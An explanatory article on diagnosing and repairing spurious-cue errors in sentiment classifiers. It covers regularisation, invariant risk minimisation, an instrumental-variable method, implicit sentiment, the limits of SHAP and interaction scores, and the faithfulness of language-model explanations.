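Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage unwanted solutions. Chew and colleagues tried to stop fine-tuning from pulling neutral words towards words of praise or blame. One version penalises changes to the pre-trained weights:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (new weight − pre-trained weight)²

Increasing λ keeps the network closer to its pre-trained state. On reviews containing "book" or "movie", it raised accuracy from 53.3% to 91.3%, close to the 95.6% of a model trained on unfiltered data. Accuracy on data with the original correlation fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%. Another version freezes the pre-trained weights and trains only a small set of added vectors and the classification layer. Its accuracy was 92.9% on the "book" and "movie" reviews and 94.2% on data with the original correlation. Both versions greatly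 reduced an extreme, artificial bias, but both rely on the pre-trained network not already sharing that bias.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses two or more training sets in which the strength of the spurious correlation differs. Suppose a cue appears in texts that are 70% positive in one set and 90% positive in the other. For a classifier that used only this cue, the best logit would be log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first set and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single value is best for both. If a genuine opinion word has the same positive share in both sets, one logit is best for both. IRM penalises the classifier when scaling its logits up or down would reduce the loss in one of the sets, which discourages reliance on the unstable cue.

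Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three datasets with three kinds of artificial correlation. The tasks were judging whether book reviews were helpful, sorting news by topic and identifying film genres. IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the correlation was reversed in the test data, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse when it still held. These results are encouraging for sentiment classifiers, but the team trained only a final layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so the tests don't show how IRM would perform in full fine-tuning. Further tests with actors' names showed that the penalty needs careful tuning when the cue has meaning of its own.

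### The instrumental-variable method

Wang and colleagues' method doesn't require a list of suspect words. It uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through that cause. The researchers use random edits to the sentence as this variable, swapping, deleting or inserting words or replacing them with synonyms.

First, they estimate a number α for each edit that describes how it scales BERT's representation of the sentence. They then assume that the prediction for an edited sentence is α × t + c, where t is the real effect of the sentence and c is the part due to confounding words. For two edits with scales α₁ and α₂ and predictions y₁ and y₂,

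α₂ × y₁ − α₁ × y₂ = (α₂ − α₁) × c

The real effect, t, cancels out when each prediction is multiplied by the other's α and one product is subtracted from the other. If t = −2, the confounding part c = 3, α₁ = 0.9 and α₂ = 0.7, the predictions are 1.2 and 1.6. The difference is 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 1.6 = −0.6, which equals (0.7 − 0.9) × 3. Training penalises the size of this difference, and therefore penalises the confounding part.

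On SemEval aspects with implicit sentiment, the score rose from 64.04 to 69.66 for restaurants and from 69.71 to 78.29 for laptops, or about 15 more correct answers in each dataset. Scores for explicit sentiment rose by less than a point. Simply adding the edited sentences to the training data didn't help, so the penalty seems to matter.

Whether the penalty works for the stated reason is less clear. The equation assumes that random edits leave the confounding part and the real sentiment unchanged, but deleting "good" or "not" can change either. If the α values are close to each other, the penalty mainly rewards similar predictions for all the edited versions, which may be useful in itself.

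The gains also depended on how many edited versions of each sentence the method used. With 16 instead of 8, the restaurant score was only 65.54. On sentences edited to give the other aspects the opposite sentiment, the method raised accuracy from 51.1% to 59.5% for laptops but only from 57.0% to 58.8% for restaurants. Opinions about other aspects evidently still misled the classifier.

### Choosing and checking a repair

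No repair method has worked best on every task. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several, including one that retrains only the final layer on a sample balanced by label and by the presence of each suspect pattern. On toxic comments, this raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%. On sentence pairs, it was no better than ordinary training, and the method that worked best was one of the weaker ones on toxic comments. They also applied the balanced retraining to the IMDB words that had failed their editing test and so were unconfirmed as a cause of errors. This did not improve accuracy, which went from 92.07% to 91.85%.

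After any repair, the developer should test the classifier on reviews that were not used to choose the repair, and measure errors separately for reviews where the cue is misleading, reviews where it is helpful and reviews without it. Reviews from another source are a harder test. Running SHAP on the new errors can then show whether the classifier has started to rely on another word, such as "Jurassic" after the developer has masked "Spielberg".

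## What can word scores show when the sentiment is implicit?

When no opinion word states the sentiment, SHAP can still reveal a stray cue word that pushed the prediction the wrong way. It can't show whether the classifier inferred the sentiment from the facts in the text, because an inference doesn't belong to any one word. In two standard review datasets, more than a quarter of the labelled cases are like this, with no opinion word about the thing under review.

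### Opinions without opinion words

Li and colleagues pair the sentence about the waiter who poured water on a guest's hand with one about a bartender who "continued to pour champagne from his reserve". Both use the verb "pour", but the first is a complaint and the second is a compliment. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what guests like, which neither sentence states.

The table gives an example of each common form. *Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Explicit Sentiment Augmentations* (Ouyang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) quotes the review about the server. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong, 2025) uses the email in a test of SHAP. The other two examples are from Li and colleagues.

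| Form | Example | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fact with a good or bad side | "10 hours of battery life" | How long laptop batteries usually last |
| Event | "The waiter poured water on my hand" | Guests don't want wet hands |
| Unmet expectation | "Our server checked on us maybe twice during the entire meal" | Good servers check more often |
| Sarcasm | "Oh great, another email" | The writer is still waiting for a late order |

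The forms overlap, and one fact can express two opinions. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a diner who wrote that all the money "went into the interior decoration" and none of it to the chefs. The human labels are positive for the decoration and negative for the chefs.

Unlike other forms of implicit sentiment, sarcasm often contains an opinion word, but the word expresses the opposite of what the writer means.

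### How much harder are these cases?

Li and colleagues measured how common implicit sentiment is in the SemEval restaurant and laptop reviews. They started from existing annotations that link each aspect to its opinion words, then checked the remaining cases by hand. They found no opinion word for the aspect in 27.47% of restaurant cases and 30.09% of laptop cases.

Some of these sentences still contain an opinion word about a different aspect, which can mislead the classifier. The count also includes neutral descriptions, such as laptop specifications, so the share of cases that express an implicit opinion is smaller.

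Li and colleagues tested a fine-tuned BERT on both kinds of case. On restaurants, it was right in 89.21% of explicit cases and 65.54% of implicit ones. On laptops, the figures were 81.47% and 69.54%. These are accuracies, not F1 scores (another common measure, which combines the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds). The arithmetic confirms this for the 853 explicit and 267 implicit restaurant cases in the test set:

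(853 × 0.8921 + 267 × 0.6554) / 1,120 ≈ 0.8357

BERT's overall accuracy on restaurants was 83.57%, and its F1 score was 77.16. Each implicit figure has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points because there are only 267 restaurant and 174 laptop cases. The gaps of 24 and 12 points are still too large to be chance.

More training data narrows the gap. Li and colleagues trained BERT further on 1.56 million sentences from Yelp for restaurants and 0.51 million from Amazon for laptops. They labelled sentences from five-star reviews positive and those from one-star reviews negative, and trained the network to give similar vectors to sentences with the same label. Like the instrumental-variable method, the extra training helped implicit cases much more, raising accuracy by about 9 points on implicit cases and 2 on explicit ones.

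Nguyen, Luu and Dang (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning Augmentation in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Implicit Sentiment*, compared larger models on the same implicit cases.

| Model | Restaurants, implicit | Laptops, implicit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.54% | 69.54% |
| BERT with the extra review sentences | 72.28% | 77.59% |
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 71.16% | 72.00% |
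| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned | 75.28% | 81.14% |
| Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), fine-tuned with generated reasoning | 82.02% | 88.00% |

Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model scores almost 7 points below the best 11-billion-parameter model on both sets, although they describe it as reaching parity with models of that size. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Flan-T5-XXL with ordinary fine-tuning scored only 75.43% on the laptop cases, below the smaller Gemma. The newest prompted models in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models handle implicit sentiment.

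### What does SHAP do with an inference?

SHAP has to divide the whole difference between the output and the base value among the words, so some words get credit even when none of them is a cue. Suppose a classifier gives the review "waited forty minutes" a logit of −1.5 for "positive", but gives 0 whenever any of the words is hidden. SHAP splits this interaction equally, so each word gets −0.5. A developer who looks at the scores sees three mildly negative words, but not the inference that forty minutes is a long time to wait.

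As with "not good", a much cruder classifier could produce the same scores, for example by adding −0.5 for "waited", −0.5 for any number and −0.5 for "minutes", regardless of how long the wait was.

| | Classifier that needs all three words | Classifier that adds up separate words |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values for "waited forty minutes" | −0.5 each | −0.5 each |
| Logit for "waited forty minutes" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
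| Logit for "waited four minutes" | 0 | −1.5 |

Only the edited review distinguishes between the two. Li and colleagues' battery examples would allow a similar test, because a classifier that interprets them correctly has to treat ten hours and one hour differently.

A real classifier will probably react to "waited" by itself, since people mention waiting mostly when they are unhappy about it. The scores will then be less even, but part of each will still come from the combination. In a longer description, each word's share is smaller. If a logit of −1.5 depended on all ten words of the sentence about the waiter, each would get −0.15.

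Unmet expectations are even harder, because the complaint is about something that didn't happen. SHAP can't score visits the server never made, and in the GPT-2 experiment it was barely better than chance at detecting deleted sentiment words.

### A stray cue or a missing inference?

A classifier can misjudge an implicit complaint because a misleading word outweighs the facts in the text, or because the model never learned what those facts imply. SHAP is useful for finding the misleading word, but it can't establish that the model never learned the implication.

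In the invented review "lovely terrace, waited forty minutes", the aspect is the service and the human label is negative. Two classifiers each label it positive, with a logit of +1.0. To keep the numbers simple, "lovely" doesn't interact with the other words, and "large" has no effect on either classifier.

| | Classifier that has learned the wait is bad | Classifier that hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of "lovely" | +2.5 | +1.0 |
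| SHAP value of "terrace" | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP values of "waited", "forty" and "minutes" | −0.5 each | 0 each |
| Logit for the review | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Logit with "large" instead of "lovely" | −1.5 | 0 |

"Lovely" has the highest score in both classifiers. In the one that has learned that the wait is bad, "lovely" causes the error, and replacing the word corrects the label. The other classifier hasn't learned this, so the replacement leaves it with no evidence and its label is no better than chance. Retraining it to ignore "lovely" wouldn't teach it that waiting is bad.

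The zeros are a hint that the classifier isn't making the inference, but they don't prove it, because a word can have a positive effect in some coalitions and a negative one in others, and the two can cancel out. Negative scores don't prove that the classifier made the inference either, as the crude classifier shows. A better test is to remove the stray cue and check whether the facts alone produce the right label, then change the facts and check whether the label changes to match.

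A BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 labelled Thogesan and colleagues' sarcastic email positive, apparently because its positive wording outweighed the facts. The email complains about waiting an extra week for something ordered two months earlier. The SHAP scores showed that "Oh great, another email" and "I just love waiting" pushed the prediction towards "positive", while "waiting an extra week" and "I ordered two months ago" pushed it towards "negative". The researchers suggest that the model took "great" and "love" literally.

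That explanation is convincing but incomplete. The scores suggest that the mention of the delay pushed the model towards a negative prediction, but too weakly. They don't show whether the model could have detected the sarcasm, which depends on the clash between "love" and the delay. Making the model ignore "love" would be a poor fix, because the word is sincere in most reviews.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that one word caused an error by their fine-tuned Gemma model in a sentence with no sentiment. The sentence, from a restaurant review, lists "classics like lasagna, fettuccine Alfredo and chicken parmigiana", and the human label for the chicken is neutral. The model labeled it positive, probably because of "classics". They didn't replace the word or compute attributions, so this is still a guess, but SHAP and a replacement test can check it.

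Even a classifier trained to detect sarcasm may rely on typical wording. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa transformer scored an F1 of 0.688 on ironic tweets and 0.788 on another sarcasm dataset, while simple classifiers based on word counts reached 0.660 and 0.730. Because these scores are so close, much of the available signal must be in the vocabulary. SHAP may therefore highlight words that are typical of sarcasm without showing what the writer is being sarcastic about.

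Newer language models seem to recognise sarcasm much more reliably. In the model rankings of *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini recognised 99.0% of a set of hard sarcastic posts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all of them. The posts differ from those in the XLM-RoBERTa tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### When a fact becomes a cue

Statements of fact can cause more errors than sarcasm. In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026) tested models on developers' comments, app reviews and posts from technical forums. Some of the models were zero-shot, meaning they classify text without training on labelled examples of the task. The researchers then sorted by hand the 68 texts that all the best zero-shot models had misclassified.

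| Cause | Share of the 68 errors |
|---|---|
| Annotators' subjective judgement | 60.29% |
| Polar facts | 22.06% |
| Politeness, such as "Thanks!" | 8.82% |
| Figurative language, including sarcasm | 4.41% |
| Other people's opinions or feelings | 4.41% |

A polar fact is a good or bad situation that the writer describes in a neutral tone, such as "this doesn't work". Polar facts caused 15 of the errors and figurative language only 3. Debatable labels are probably overrepresented among these errors, as with the reviews that every BERT-based classifier misclassified, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary errors.

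Only 19 of the 68 texts were also misclassified by all five fine-tuned models, and just one of those was a polar fact. For the other 14 polar facts, at least one fine-tuned model got the label right. A likely reason is that the models learned during fine-tuning which facts developers treat as bad. If "doesn't work" appears often enough with a negative label, the classifier can learn it as a cue without reasoning about software. SHAP can then find the phrase in the same way as it finds "terrible", even though a person still has to infer the sentiment.

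The same thing may have happened when Li and colleagues trained BERT on sentences from one-star and five-star reviews. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether BERT used the extra data to learn to reason about service and batteries or to learn many more phrases that unhappy customers use.

### Scoring phrases and sentences

Treating "waited forty minutes" as one player gives the phrase the whole −1.5, but someone has to choose the phrase first. If the software splits it into "waited" and "forty minutes", each part gets −0.75, and the scores again don't show that the effect comes from the combination.

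Thogesan and colleagues use a grammar parser to choose which phrases to score, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. The software hides each phrase by replacing it with padding tokens. However, the phrases overlap. In "Read the book, forget the movie!", "forget the movie" and "the movie" get separate scores, although hiding the longer phrase also hides the shorter one. In an ordinary Shapley game, each word belongs to only one player, the unit that receives a score. When players overlap, the same words can get credit several times, and the scores don't have to add up to the output.

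The researchers also calculated scores at two stages inside BERT, the initial word vectors and the later layers, and added them together. "Forget the movie" pushed towards "negative" at the first stage and towards "positive" at the second. The researchers read such changes as the model's interpretation developing from layer to layer. The changes could equally be a side effect of the method, and the study didn't test the scores against edits to the text, other methods or human judgement.

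SHAP rankings can be more consistent across runs when they score whole sentences instead of tokens. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) computed both kinds of score ten times for each text, using the same classifiers. They then measured how much the top quarter of the ranking overlapped between runs, from 0% (nothing in common) to 100% (identical lists). On IMDB reviews, the typical overlap was 62 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens.

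Much of this advantage arises because short reviews have few possible coalitions of sentences. The software could run the classifier more than 2,048 times per review, enough to cover every coalition in a review of up to 11 sentences, so it could compute the scores for short reviews exactly instead of estimating them. The gain also depended on treating each sentence as a player from the start. When Zafar and colleagues added up token scores instead, the resulting sentence scores often varied more than the token scores did.

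They also trained two copies of BERT from different random starting points and compared their explanations. On IMDB, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. This comparison also favors sentences, because an eight-sentence review has only 28 possible top pairs, so two rankings can match by chance. On Wikipedia articles, which the models classified as promotional or neutral, the token rankings were more consistent than the sentence rankings.

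When sentiment is implicit, a sentence score can show that the sentence about the waiter lowered the output even when no word in it stands out. But the score measures only how the output changes when the sentence is present. The change could come from the event the sentence describes, one word in it or its contrast with the previous sentence.

Highlighted sentences may not help people much either. Zafar and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of IMDB reviews and highlighted about 10% of the text for some participants. Participants were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. The difference between sentences and words was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants were not looking for the causes of errors, but the result is a reason not to assume that highlights make a text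 easier to understand.

### Scoring interactions

Interaction scores give credit to groups of words, so nobody has to choose the phrase in advance. For words i and j and a coalition S that contains neither, the interaction is:

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

In the review about waiting, the interaction between "waited" and "forty" is 0 when "minutes" is hidden and −1.5 when it is visible, so the average is −0.75. The other two pairs have the same average. The three averages add up to −2.25, which is larger in magnitude than the classifier's whole output.

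The worked example from shapiq uses an index called k-SII, which corrects for this by adjusting the scores of the single words. With groups of up to two words, each word's score is its SHAP value minus half of its pair scores:

−0.5 − ½ × (−0.75 − 0.75) = +0.25

The total is now right, since 3 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −1.5. But every word has a positive score even though no word raises the output in any coalition, so a developer could easily conclude that "forty" is mild praise.

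Another index, Shapley–Taylor, divides the output differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as generalising Shapley values to groups of words, with its own axioms. When it covers groups of up to two words, each word's score is only its effect when all the other words are hidden, and the pairs share the rest.

| Method | Each word | Each pair | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
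| SHAP | −0.5 | not scored | not scored |
| k-SII, up to pairs | +0.25 | −0.75 | not scored |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | −0.5 | not scored |
| Either index, up to three words | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

All four rows describe the same classifier, and each adds up to −1.5. The two indices agree once they can score groups as large as the interaction. But the developer doesn't know how large that is, and the number of groups grows quickly with their size. A 20-word review has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. The example from shapiq scores only single words and pairs. For the six words of "I really loved this amazing film", it produces 21 scores, estimated from at most 50 runs of the classifier.

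Unlike word scores, an interaction score of −1.5 for the three words together would rule out the crude classifier that adds up separate effects. It wouldn't show the classifier has learned that forty minutes is a long wait, because one that had memorised "waited forty minutes" from its training reviews would get the same score. Interaction scores, like SHAP values, also depend on the classifier's outputs for partly hidden texts, so an unusual output caused by a placeholder can look like an interaction.

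### Asking for a written explanation

A language model can write out an inference that no word score can express, for example, that forty minutes is longer than diners expect to wait. It remains unclear whether this explanation describes what the classifier did.

Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, used language models to score product feedback and explain each score. The best accuracy was 94%. However, respondents had first chosen five adjectives to describe the product and could then explain their choices. These adjectives are opinion words, so the sentiment was less implicit than the title suggests. The models also consistently rated their own confidence as high, so the ratings help little in deciding which explanations to distrust.

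*SAINT* (Yimam, Belay and colleagues, 2026) compares word attributions for fine-tuned classifiers with the words that language models tag as expressing the sentiment. The attributions come from integrated gradients, not SHAP. One expert per language marked the positive and negative passages in roughly 1,500 to 1,900 posts each in Amharic, English, German and Hausa. The study scores both methods against these markings with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

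| | Agreement with the experts, four languages | English only |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on fine-tuned classifiers | 6 to 24 | 6 to 13 |
| Tags from GPT-4.1-mini | 34 to 44 | 35 |

GPT-4.1-mini clearly chose words that people find more plausible than the attributions did, but part of the gap comes from the set-up. Its prompt explained the tagging rules, while the attributions came from classifiers trained only to label whole posts. The researchers also used a threshold of zero, so even a tiny score could cause a neutral word to be tagged as positive or negative. When a classifier mislabelled a post, its attributions usually differed from the experts' annotations as well, which is useful to a developer looking for the cause of an error.

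The comparison therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The prompt also asked GPT-4.1-mini to justify its label in one sentence, but the study scored only the tags. Yimam and colleagues caution that a language model's explanation may fit the problem without matching how the model reached its answer. The mismatch is greater when GPT-4.1-mini explains a fine-tuned BERT's prediction, because it has no access to BERT's internal computations.

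One way to connect an explanation to a prediction is to include the explanation in the classifier's input. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short analysis of each review, which they added to the input of their Gemma model. They report that this helped on restaurant reviews, where overall accuracy rose from 89.46% to 89.63%, or two more correct answers out of 1,120. But accuracy on implicit cases fell from 75.28% to 74.53% for restaurants and from 81.14% to 76.00% for laptops.

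The researchers blame over-interpretation for the drop on laptops. For example, human annotators labelled the review sentence "No installation disk (DVD) is included" neutral. GPT-4o's analysis described this as an objective fact but added that the missing disk probably caused inconvenience, and Gemma's prediction changed from neutral to negative. The human label is debatable, since a missing disk looks much like a polar fact. When Nguyen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step before answering, accuracy on implicit cases also fell in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth.

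Even an explanation in the input isn't necessarily the reason for the prediction. In the chicken parmigiana example, GPT-4o's analysis described the sentence as an objective list but also suggested that the diner was satisfied. Gemma answered "neutral", so it presumably gave more weight to one part of the analysis than to another, but a reader couldn't have known which from the analysis alone.

One advantage of a written explanation over a list of scores is that it contains a claim specific enough to test. If the claim is that the long wait caused the negative label, the developer can change "forty minutes" to "four minutes" and run the classifier again. If the logit hardly changes, the explanation was wrong about this classifier, even if it sounded sensible.
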